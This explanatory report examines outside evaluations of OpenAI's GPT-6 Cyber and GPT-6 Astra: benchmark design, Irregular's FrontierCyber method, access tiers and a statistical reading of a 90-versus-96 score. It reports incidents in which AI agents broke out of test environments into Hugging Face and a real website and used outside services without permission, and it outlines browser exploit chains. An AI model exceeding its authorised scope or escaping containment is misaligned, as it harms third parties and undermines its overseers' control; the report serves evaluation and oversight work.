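# Outside evaluations of GPT-6 Cyber and how it compares with other cyber-capable AI models

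## What is GPT-6 Cyber, and how are AI models' hacking skills tested?

GPT-6 Cyber is an AI model for computer security work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 5 November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers. The model searches software for flaws that an attacker could use, builds working attacks to confirm them, and helps to develop fixes. Security researchers test a server's defences by finding and exploiting flaws, the same methods criminals use to break in. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI limits access because the model could be misused for cyberattacks.

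GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose flagship that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that OpenAI trained this version specifically for authorised vulnerability research, and that it is the company's fourth security model of the year. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later update called GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, twelve days after GPT-6 Cyber came out.

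OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to keep to the targets a researcher has authorised. In July, AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) had broken out of OpenAI's test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI based a new test on that break-in, which measures whether a model stays in bounds, not how well it hacks. Riley reported that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, against 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

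OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a security model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from. GPT-5.6 Cyber was better at turning known flaws into attacks on one test and at finding new flaws on another. It did worse than Sol on a third test, which also gave points for the written report, and OpenAI attributed the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports.

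### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. In August, OpenAI described a flaw in Google's Chrome browser that went through all these stages.

When someone opens a web page, Chrome runs small programs that come with the page. V8, the component that runs them, makes them faster by leaving out checks that seem unnecessary. The vulnerability was that in one place V8 left out a check it needed, so an undefined value could turn into a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could treat the position as valid and access memory beyond the end of the list. An exploit would be a web page that triggers the mistake on purpose, overwrites memory and runs the attacker's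 code.

One flaw was not enough for a serious attack, because V8 keeps its memory inside a sandbox, a fenced-off area, and getting out generally takes a second flaw. GPT-5.6 Cyber found both, and together they make an exploit chain. OpenAI's staff checked the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the flaw now catalogued as CVE-2026-15903. That flaw stopped being a zero-day once Google knew of it, and an exploit for it should fail on any browser with the fix installed.

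Finding the flaw, exploiting it and fixing it are different skills. Most tests cover only one or two of them.

### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and refusals

Ordinary users of OpenAI's models face two layers of protection. Filters outside the model block requests that look like misuse, and the model itself is trained to refuse some requests. Both layers also hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders run into high refusal rates across the leading models.

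Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives access to general models without the outer filters but with their trained refusals intact, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red gives access to the Cyber models, which OpenAI trains to refuse less, for work such as building exploits and breaking into systems with their owners' permission. OpenAI controls both tiers through identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Since September, it has also required individual account holders to use hardware security keys.

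A test OpenAI ran on the previous generation of models shows how much the trained refusals matter. OpenAI sent the models requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and counted how many they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all of the increase on these requests came from the retraining, not from lifting the outer filters.

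A model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that tries and fails. Testers who want to measure the most a model can do therefore turn off its safeguards, the filters and blocks that apply to ordinary users. Testing this way carries risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Refusals also complicate any comparison between GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. If Astra refuses a task that GPT-6 Cyber attempts, the gap between their scores is partly a difference in willingness, and a reader who attributes it all to skill will overrate GPT-6 Cyber.

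### What "Critical" means

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity. The term comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for deciding when a model needs special protection. The framework has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it removes the bottlenecks that keep cyberattacks from growing in scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

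- Equipped with tools and without human help, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI means harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development.

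OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) included expert-led trials against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser trial, Astra built an exploit chain that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. In the operating system trial, it combined several flaws to give a user with no special rights full control of the machine.

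So the rating does not distinguish GPT-6 Cyber from its parent model. Critical is the top level, and two models that pass its threshold may differ a little or a lot in capability. In the previous generation, OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber the same rating, High, although their test results differed.

OpenAI also assigns the rating itself. A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's management decides. The definition of the rating may change, too. Constantin (2026) reported in mid-August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI still used the two conditions from 2025 when it rated Astra two weeks later.

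### Three kinds of test

Every test of hacking skill runs the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, a memory and a limit on time or steps. The harness can change the result. In one test in August, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Cyber when OpenAI allowed each model 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with 600 turns.

In the most controlled kind of test, the model gets a known flaw and has to write a working exploit. In ExploitGym, for example, the model succeeds if it gets code of its choosing to run on the target. ExploitBench, which uses flaws in V8, is harder because more defences stay switched on and the model gets less information about the flaw. Tests like these are easy to score and repeat, since every model faces the same tasks and the exploit either works or fails. They are good for comparing models' skill at exploitation, but they show little about whether a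 model could have found the flaw itself.

Known flaws also tend to appear in training data, along with other people's explanations of them. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI was concerned about this contamination and built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. The original test also can no longer rank the top models, because a better model cannot beat a perfect score.

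Other tests require the model to find its own way into a real system. The main example is FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the targets are off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no route laid out in advance. A success is strong evidence of skill because the model had to discover a flaw as well as exploit it. A failure is harder to interpret because nobody can be certain that the target had a usable flaw, and Irregular can only sort its targets by predicted difficulty. Real products also change as their makers repair them, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

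The last kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the older GPT-5.5. A range tests whether a model can follow a long plan and recover from mistakes, which a single exploit does not require. But its designers make sure the attack is possible, and the network may have no security team trying to remove the intruder. The number of attempts is also often small. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 7 to 2 would occur by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

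### Who runs the tests, and who can

OpenAI has an advantage in testing its own models because it can run any version, with any safeguards off, for as long as it likes. But it also chooses the tests, the harness and which results to publish, and it has a financial interest in good results. In August it used internal implementations of ExploitGym and ExploitBench, so other laboratories' scores on tests with those names may not be comparable.

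A contractor such as Irregular brings its own tests, so the model's maker doesn't choose the tasks, but the contractor still depends on the maker's cooperation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and Irregular's earlier article on GPT-5.6 Sol both describe the evaluations as work done with OpenAI, and the earlier article also acknowledges OpenAI's commitment to testing. This cooperation is a reason to distinguish such tests from those of a body with no business ties to the maker, though it isn't evidence that the results are biased.

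Government testers come closest to that. The best known is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models. It has no model to sell, though it too depends on the maker for access before a release. Not all of AISI's evaluations test hacking skills. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's evaluations of alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and monitorability (how well people can oversee the model by reading its reasoning).

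Universities, benchmark sites and individual researchers can buy access to most AI models and run whatever tests they like. OpenAI's restrictions keep nearly all of them from using GPT-6 Cyber, so anyone who doubts a published score cannot simply rerun the test. An outsider would need approval for Daybreak Red and, at first, a place in a select group within it. By default, requests through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from an approved network. OpenAI said at the release that all Red customers would get the model over the following weeks, which would allow more outsiders to test it, but OpenAI would still decide who gets access.

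Far more people can use GPT-6 Astra than GPT-6 Cyber, but most of them get it with its safeguards on, so a hacking test by an ordinary customer would measure refusals as much as ability. OpenAI's rivals also restrict access. Riley notes that Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first and that Anthropic sorts its security customers into three access tiers. Riley's report on the GPT-6 Cyber launch has a result from only one outside tester, Irregular, which found the model broadly comparable to Astra but stronger on long tasks with many steps.

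## Which outside test put GPT-6 Cyber level with Astra, and which Astra was it?

Irregular's FrontierCyber test put GPT-6 Cyber roughly level with GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model it is built on. The news site Implicator reported the scores on 5 November 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of the 288 challenges and Astra solved 96. GPT-6 Cyber did better on tasks that needed sustained work over many steps, but neither model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

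OpenAI now has two models called Astra, and Irregular compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-6 Astra, the model it was built from. The result therefore means that OpenAI's extra security training did not raise GPT-6 Cyber's total above GPT-6 Astra's. If Irregular had used GPT-6.2 Astra, the same result would mean that GPT-6 Cyber roughly matched a newer general model.

### Why "Astra" means GPT-6 Astra

Implicator writes only "Astra" in its sentence about Irregular's test. The only Astra named in the rest of the article is GPT-6 Astra, and no other Astra was on the market the day the article appeared.

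| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI warns about the hacking skills of an upcoming model, "Astra" |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber, and Implicator reports Irregular's result |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions two models released between the Astras, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which also implies that no other Astra came between them. The two differ enough that confusing them would matter. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. AISI also treated them as separate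 models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The release dates don't quite settle the question, because outside testers often get a model before the public does. Some reviewers evidently had GPT-6.2 Astra early, because Keverenge reports that OpenAI blamed some of the bad early reviews on their missing last-minute improvements. So Irregular could in principle have had a copy by early November.

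The reported score is very unlikely to have come from such a copy. Riley's article, published the same day as Implicator's, also reports Irregular's comparison and writes plain "Astra". But he introduces GPT-6 Cyber as a version of GPT-6 Astra and writes that it has the same Critical rating that "Astra received at its September launch". Only GPT-6 Astra launched in September, so he means that model there. In the next paragraph he compares GPT-6 Cyber with "Astra" on Irregular's test and gives no sign that he means a different model.

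OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra just "Astra", both in its August warning, before the release, and throughout the GPT-6 Astra system card's account of Irregular's earlier test. A reporter working from OpenAI's documents in early November would naturally have done the same. The short name became ambiguous only on 17 November, when OpenAI gave it to a second model. GPT-6.2 Astra is now the flagship, so people reading Implicator's article today can easily take "Astra" to mean the wrong model.

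Irregular changed its test between September and November, so we can't tell from Astra's two totals whether the model had changed too. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in September, and "Astra" solved 96 of 288 (33%) in November. The hardest group of challenges also seems to have grown. OpenAI counted seven in September's top tier, which Irregular calls Elite, while Implicator's report on the November test put 15 in the hardest group.

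### Where the result comes from

OpenAI published Irregular's finding in the system card for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, links to the card, and Riley notes that the card names Irregular. Irregular published its own article about GPT-6 Astra in September, but it does not appear to have published one about GPT-6 Cyber.

This makes the November result harder to check than the September one. For September, readers can compare the tester's account with the maker's, and the two match. Irregular and OpenAI both report that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Both also report that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on a second set of tests and solved 20 of 22 challenges in a third. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, but its summary omits the breakdown by difficulty.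 According to Irregular's article, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones.

OpenAI has accurately repeated Irregular's numbers before, which is a decent reason to trust the 90 and the 96. But the two models' similar totals don't show whether their results were also similar at each level of difficulty. Checking that would require a comparable breakdown for November.

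The two news reports also differ on whose test contained the hardest challenges, which went unsolved. Implicator places them in Irregular's test, while Riley writes that neither model got past fully hardened targets "in OpenAI's own challenge set". Both could be right if OpenAI ran a similar set itself. Riley may also have mistakenly attributed Irregular's finding to OpenAI, since his wording is close to what both companies wrote about Irregular's test in September. The difference does not affect the comparison, because the two models failed equally in both reports.

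However, GPT-6 Astra had already broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in the trials behind its Critical rating. Each tester decides what counts as hardened. OpenAI reports that the operating system attack took no more than 12 hours.

### "Level with" and "broadly comparable"

"Level with" comes from the page description of Implicator's article, the short summary that a search engine or link preview can display. The article itself says "broadly comparable". Riley uses the same words, so they probably come from the system card.

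GPT-6 Cyber solved six fewer challenges than Astra, a gap of about two percentage points. Whether a gap that small means anything depends on how the test works, but a reader told only that GPT-6 Cyber was "level with" Astra wouldn't know that Astra was ahead.

The description also omits the one area where GPT-6 Cyber did better, which was long tasks with many steps. This matters because much real security work involves such tasks. A researcher may have to study an unfamiliar program, test several theories about where it is weak, and start again when an attack fails halfway.

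Riley does not say which of Irregular's tests showed the advantage. In September, Irregular ran three sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra:

- FrontierCyber, which Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes as a measure of attack skills on real systems with their normal defences in place.
- CyScenarioBench, made up of long operations in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures along the way.
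- Atomic Challenges, which are short, well-defined tasks in attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection.

If Irregular used the same three tests in November, the advantage on long tasks may well come from CyScenarioBench. In that case, the totals of 90 and 96 would not include it, and "level with" would describe the result on one of Irregular's tests while leaving out another that GPT-6 Cyber won. If the advantage comes from the longer challenges within FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Cyber must have done worse than Astra on the shorter ones to end up six behind. The published totals fit both explanations. There was room for improvement on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-6 Astra failed about four attempts in ten in September, although it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

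The short version also leaves out that OpenAI and Irregular disagree. Riley reports OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, then writes that Irregular "put the gap with Astra closer".

### Did Irregular test Astra with its safeguards on?

Astra's access setting is not known. Riley does not give it, and Irregular's September article does not give one for the earlier test either. The setting matters because Astra may have refused some of the 288 challenges, in which case its score of 96 understates its skill.

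Irregular probably tested Astra with at least some of the safeguards removed. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that an Irregular test from July had run with lowered safeguards. Astra's September results also suggest this, since a model that kept refusing could not have achieved them. Astra succeeded in every attempt at Irregular's short tasks in network attack and in exploiting flaws, and it built working attacks on a widely used database system and on the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code.

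Its weakest result in September was on evasion, where it succeeded 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals could partly explain this, or the tasks could just be hard.

Even with the outer filters off, Astra's training could have made it more likely than GPT-6 Cyber to refuse tasks. Any correction for this would raise Astra's score, so it cannot support the claim that GPT-6 Cyber is the better hacker on FrontierCyber, and it might widen Astra's lead.

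### Irregular and OpenAI

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a private company. OpenAI describes it as a frontier AI security lab that develops defences and tests how well models can carry out attacks. The two have worked together since at least 2025, when Irregular evaluated GPT-5 at OpenAI's request. Irregular also has ties to OpenAI's rivals. Its article *A Frontier Fortnight*, about new models that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2025, describes the company as a "trusted partner". OpenAI similarly refers to Irregular as one of its external testing partners.

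Irregular writes the challenges, runs the models and counts the successes, but OpenAI provides the model and has a say in the test conditions. After the incident in July, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. A tester that needs the developer's permission for these things is not fully independent, even if it scores honestly. OpenAI also published the GPT-6 Cyber result.

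The commercial tie is another reason for caution, since Irregular has an interest in staying on good terms with AI developers. Irregular nonetheless concludes in its September article that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

A wish to please OpenAI seems unlikely to explain this result. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber as "a major leap in security research", but Irregular found that it solved slightly fewer challenges than a two-month-old model. OpenAI still gave GPT-6 Cyber its highest cybersecurity rating, so it gained little if the modest score made the model look less dangerous in the system card.

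The bigger problem is that nobody else can repeat the test. OpenAI limits access, and Irregular withholds the technical details of the flaws its tests uncover because some are still unfixed in products that people use. Irregular reports those flaws to the companies and projects responsible for the software. They can confirm independently of OpenAI and Irregular that a flaw is real, which verifies some of the successes but not the total or the failures.

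Irregular's work can fairly be called an outside test, but it was independent only in that OpenAI did not set or mark the tasks.

### The misconfigured test environment

Irregular has also mishandled at least one of its own tests. On 29 July, it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the public internet during a test meant to be sealed off. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 4 August and stressed that it was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face.

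The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated environment. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but an error in its setup gave them access. In one exercise, the name of the made-up target happened to match a real web address. The model attacked the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, then found and used login details for it. According to OpenAI, this took only a basic vulnerability and no clever escape from the test environment.

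Irregular paused the tests, told the affected parties and added protections. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular's audit was unfinished and had so far found no effects beyond the website's own data. Irregular had also reported related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment. OpenAI disclosed in the same post that GPT-5.6 Sol had used real outside services without permission during an AISI test that summer, in which internet access was deliberately switched on.

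The July incident was mainly a containment failure, but it could also have affected scores. A model with unexpected internet access can look things up, and Irregular notes that some FrontierCyber challenges can involve exploiting a known vulnerability, for which a published explanation might help. A tester who believes the environment is sealed would not account for that help.

Nothing suggests that this happened in the tests of either Astra or GPT-6 Cyber. The July exercise differed in type from FrontierCyber, and Irregular had since added its new protections. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Irregular reported using sealed environments without public internet access, but Irregular had also believed in July that its environment was sealed.

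## How does Irregular's test work, and does the gap between 90 and 96 matter?

The gap between 90 and 96 is too small to show whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Cyber is better on FrontierCyber, because chance could easily produce it. A large difference between the two models is unlikely, though. By comparison, Irregular found a 23-point gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in September.

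### A challenge from start to finish

Irregular builds every FrontierCyber challenge from an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system under attack, such as a phone, a router, a database, or an image library inside a service that processes uploaded files. The objective is what the model must achieve, such as reading a protected file, running its own code, or keeping its access after a device restarts. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools and passwords, what it knows about the target, and how much time or text it may use.

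Some objectives are narrow, such as writing a spreadsheet file that makes a program read memory it shouldn't. Others cover a whole attack. For example, the model may only be able to send a text message to a phone, and from there it has to gain access that survives a reboot. One model in that situation tried to use the message to trigger the phone's voice assistant.

In one example from September, Astra targeted a modern phone with current updates, working through an app that had permission to read text messages but not change them. Astra reverse-engineered parts of the phone's software and found a flaw that let the app edit or delete messages anyway. Irregular reports that Astra tried the attack on its own databases before using it on the target message.

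Small changes to the environment can open or close a route to the objective. Installing an extra app or putting the model on the same network as the target might be enough. Irregular therefore resets the system between runs and gives every model the same objective and starting position. From there, the models can take completely different routes.

To solve a challenge, a model has to produce a flag, a hidden value that it can obtain only by achieving the objective. The flag might be in a protected database or in a file that the model has no permission to read. Describing a convincing attack without getting the flag doesn't count. The 90 and the 96 are fairly reliable counts because no judge had to decide whether an attack looked good enough.

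FrontierCyber counts completed attacks, so a model earns no solve for a flaw it doesn't use in one. Irregular could have counted the flaws models found in popular software, but it argues that such counts depend too much on luck, timing and the choice of target. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker, for instance because the faulty code never runs in the program's usual setup.

Some challenges, however, use older software with known flaws, so not every solved challenge involves a new discovery. Irregular marks these challenges, but the two totals combine them with the rest, so readers can't tell from them which model found more zero-days.

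### Predicted difficulty and partial progress

Because Irregular plants no flaws, it can't know beforehand how hard a challenge is. It estimates the difficulty from features of the target, such as the programming language, how closely security researchers have already examined the code, how many steps an attack would probably need, and which defences it would have to get past. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. For a phone, it starts from the score for the most similar software, such as a browser if the attack arrives through a web link, and adjusts it for the device.

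After the runs, Irregular checks these predictions against what the models achieved. Software confirms the flags, and experts review attacks that need interpretation. An AI scoring agent helps the experts read the records, but it can't mark a challenge as solved without proof.

Irregular also records partial progress. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular puts an app with a unique name on the phone, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning during an attack through the browser, the model has probably found a real flaw. The model gets credit for that even if it never reaches the flag, but the challenge doesn't count as solved.

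In September, Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

Astra did better than Sol in every band except Elite, where neither model solved anything. But Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. Chance could explain this pattern, since Medium and Hard together contain at most 219 challenges, but these results don't show that the Medium challenges were easier than the Hard ones. The labels are best read as rough forecasts. Irregular warns that a single prediction can be wrong and that only results across the whole set are meaningful.

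A total also counts a solved Easy task the same as a Hard one, but Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach.

### The best harness

In July, Irregular reported GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates with whichever harness did best. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, because a poor harness could make it fail at tasks it could otherwise complete.

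Reporting the best harness's score also pushes scores up a little, because even if two harnesses are equally good, one will do better by luck. The effect mostly cancels out when both models are tested with the same harnesses. If Irregular tried more harnesses with one model than with the other, the extra tries could account for part of a six-challenge gap.

Irregular does not say in its September article how it chose the harness. According to the July article, Irregular ran the test with the safeguards off.

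### CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges

Irregular has also run FrontierCyber and its two other sets of tests on another developer's model, GLM-5.2, and describes this work in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

CyScenarioBench is the set of long operations. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company studies real break-ins, maps the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new simulated networks around similar decisions. The networks include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees, some more gullible than others. In some scenarios, the model has to find login details in recordings of meetings. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. It acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce real defenders and that its tools for tracking how errors build up are still crude.

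In September, Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and Sol solved six. One of Astra's nine was a scenario no OpenAI model had solved before.

Irregular's 22 short Atomic Challenges include network attack tasks, which test whether a model can understand a group of simulated devices, plan, and react when circumstances change.

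| Atomic Challenges, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra's averages were perfect in two of the three areas, so GPT-6 Cyber could not do better there. Both of the challenges Astra never solved were therefore in the third area, evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 at least once in July. If the tasks were the same, Astra failed two that its weaker predecessor had solved, perhaps through bad luck or because it refused them.

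### Why scores from different months don't form a trend

Five FrontierCyber totals for these three models have come out since July:

| Test (2026) | Model | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 197 | 9.6% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 226 | 15.0% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 | 38.1% |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | 96 of 288 | 33.3% |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 90 of 288 | 31.3% |

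GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose by more than half in about two months, and GPT-6 Astra's then fell by almost five points. These shifts happened because the test changed, not because the models' abilities did, so the numbers don't form a single series.

Irregular calls each fixed version of FrontierCyber a snapshot. A snapshot specifies the date, challenges, software versions, starting positions and scoring rules. Irregular needs snapshots because its targets are real products that their makers keep fixing. Once someone publishes a flaw, a model tested on an older version of the software may also recall the flaw instead of discovering it.

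Irregular requires models to run on the same snapshot and at the same time for their scores to be comparable. If one model is tested in June and another in September on an identical snapshot, Irregular doesn't consider the scores comparable, because the challenges may have become easier in between.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's July challenges, recounted by Irregular, shows how quickly this can happen. Sol had to break out of a sandbox. In the history of the sandbox software's source code, it found a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began and that the installed version lacked. Sol identified the flaw, built an attack and captured the flag five hours after the fix was added. The developers released the corrected version four days later. A model tested on the newest version the following week could not have used this flaw. If it were tested on the old version instead, explanations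 of the flaw would have had more time to appear.

The mix of challenges also changed. If all 226 of September's challenges were still in the test in November and Astra solved the same 86 again, it solved only 10 of the 62 new ones, which could mean that Irregular had added mostly difficult targets. But Irregular may also have removed or updated old challenges, and Astra may have failed on some that it had solved before, so the totals don't show what happened.

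GPT-5.6 Sol may also have changed a little. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the scores listed for older models may come from later versions of those models. Chance probably played a part too, since Sol's 19 and 34 are small numbers.

Scores are therefore only soundly comparable within the same month. In September, Irregular ran Sol and Astra on the same snapshot, and Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. In November, GPT-6 Cyber and Astra were both scored out of 288, which suggests that they also faced the same snapshot but doesn't prove that they ran at the same time. If Irregular had tested Astra some weeks earlier, repairs and newly published flaws could have shifted either total by a few challenges, which matters when the gap is only six.

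### Could chance explain the six challenges?

GPT-6 Cyber solved 31.3% of the challenges and Astra 33.3%, a gap of 2.1 points before rounding. A rough way to judge this gap is to pretend that each model faced its own random selection of 288 challenges. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is then:

√(0.3125 × 0.6875 / 288 + 0.3333 × 0.6667 / 288) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points

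That is nearly twice the gap. The 95% interval for Astra's lead runs from about −5.6 to +9.7 points, with negative numbers meaning GPT-6 Cyber is ahead. The same calculation for September gives an interval of 15 to 31 points for Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, so FrontierCyber can detect a large difference between two models.

Both models apparently faced the same challenges, which allows a better comparison. Challenges that both or neither solved don't help distinguish the models, so the comparison depends on those that only one solved. Astra must have solved six more of these than GPT-6 Cyber, but we can't tell from the published totals how many there were altogether.

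An exact sign test treats each of these challenges as a coin toss. If the models are equally good, either one is as likely as the other to be the one that solved it. The p-value is the probability that the tosses would come out at least as lopsided as they did. Here are some of the ways in which the results could have overlapped:

| Both solved | Only Astra solved | Only GPT-6 Cyber solved | p-value |
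|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 89 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 88 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 80 | 16 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 26 | 20 | 0.46 |

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Astra's lead meets that standard only if Astra solved every challenge that GPT-6 Cyber solved, plus six more.

GPT-6 Cyber was very likely to solve at least one. These are long searches through unfamiliar software, and a model that starts in a different place may find a different flaw or none. Even the same model, run twice, would probably not solve exactly the same set. GPT-6 Cyber also had extra training in vulnerability research, which is another reason its successes and failures would differ from another model's.

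The same model can score differently when Irregular tests it again. Between July and September, GPT-5.6 Sol's averages on the Atomic Challenges fell from 98% to 94% in network attack, from 91% to 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 56% to 51% in evasion. Its CyScenarioBench average barely changed, from 28% to 27%. Since all three Atomic averages fell, the cause may have been a change in the harness or the tasks, not just luck. Each of those three drops is larger than the 2.1 points that separate GPT-6 Cyber from Astra on FrontierCyber.

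The sign test also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that both models had the same conditions and number of attempts, and it counts a refusal as a failure. It further assumes that success on one challenge has no bearing on success on another, which is doubtful here. Irregular combines a range of targets with a range of objectives, so the same phone or database may appear in several challenges, and finding one flaw might be enough to solve them all. Astra's six extra solves could conceivably come from a single discovery, in which case even a p-value of 0.03 would overstate the evidence.

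"Broadly comparable" is a fair description of the two totals. They limit how far apart the two models are likely to be, though they don't prove that the models are equally good. For example, if Astra alone solved 16 challenges and GPT-6 Cyber alone solved 10, the 95% interval for Astra's lead would run from −1.4 to +5.5 points. GPT-6 Cyber might then be very slightly better at this kind of task, or Astra modestly better. Either way, OpenAI's additional security training did not produce a gain close to the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, at least on FrontierCyber.

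### What the totals leave out

Two models can solve the same number of challenges at very different costs. In September, Astra's successes cost roughly a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's across Irregular's three sets of tests, assuming the same price per token (a small unit of text) for both models. Irregular made this estimate, and OpenAI published it. In the previous round, Sol's successes cost about the same as the older GPT-5.5's, or slightly more.

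Cost matters a lot to a security team that wants to check thousands of programs, and to an attacker with a limited budget. Many customers would be right to prefer GPT-6 Cyber if solving its 90 challenges cost half as much as solving Astra's 96, but they would have a reason to stay with Astra if it cost twice as much.

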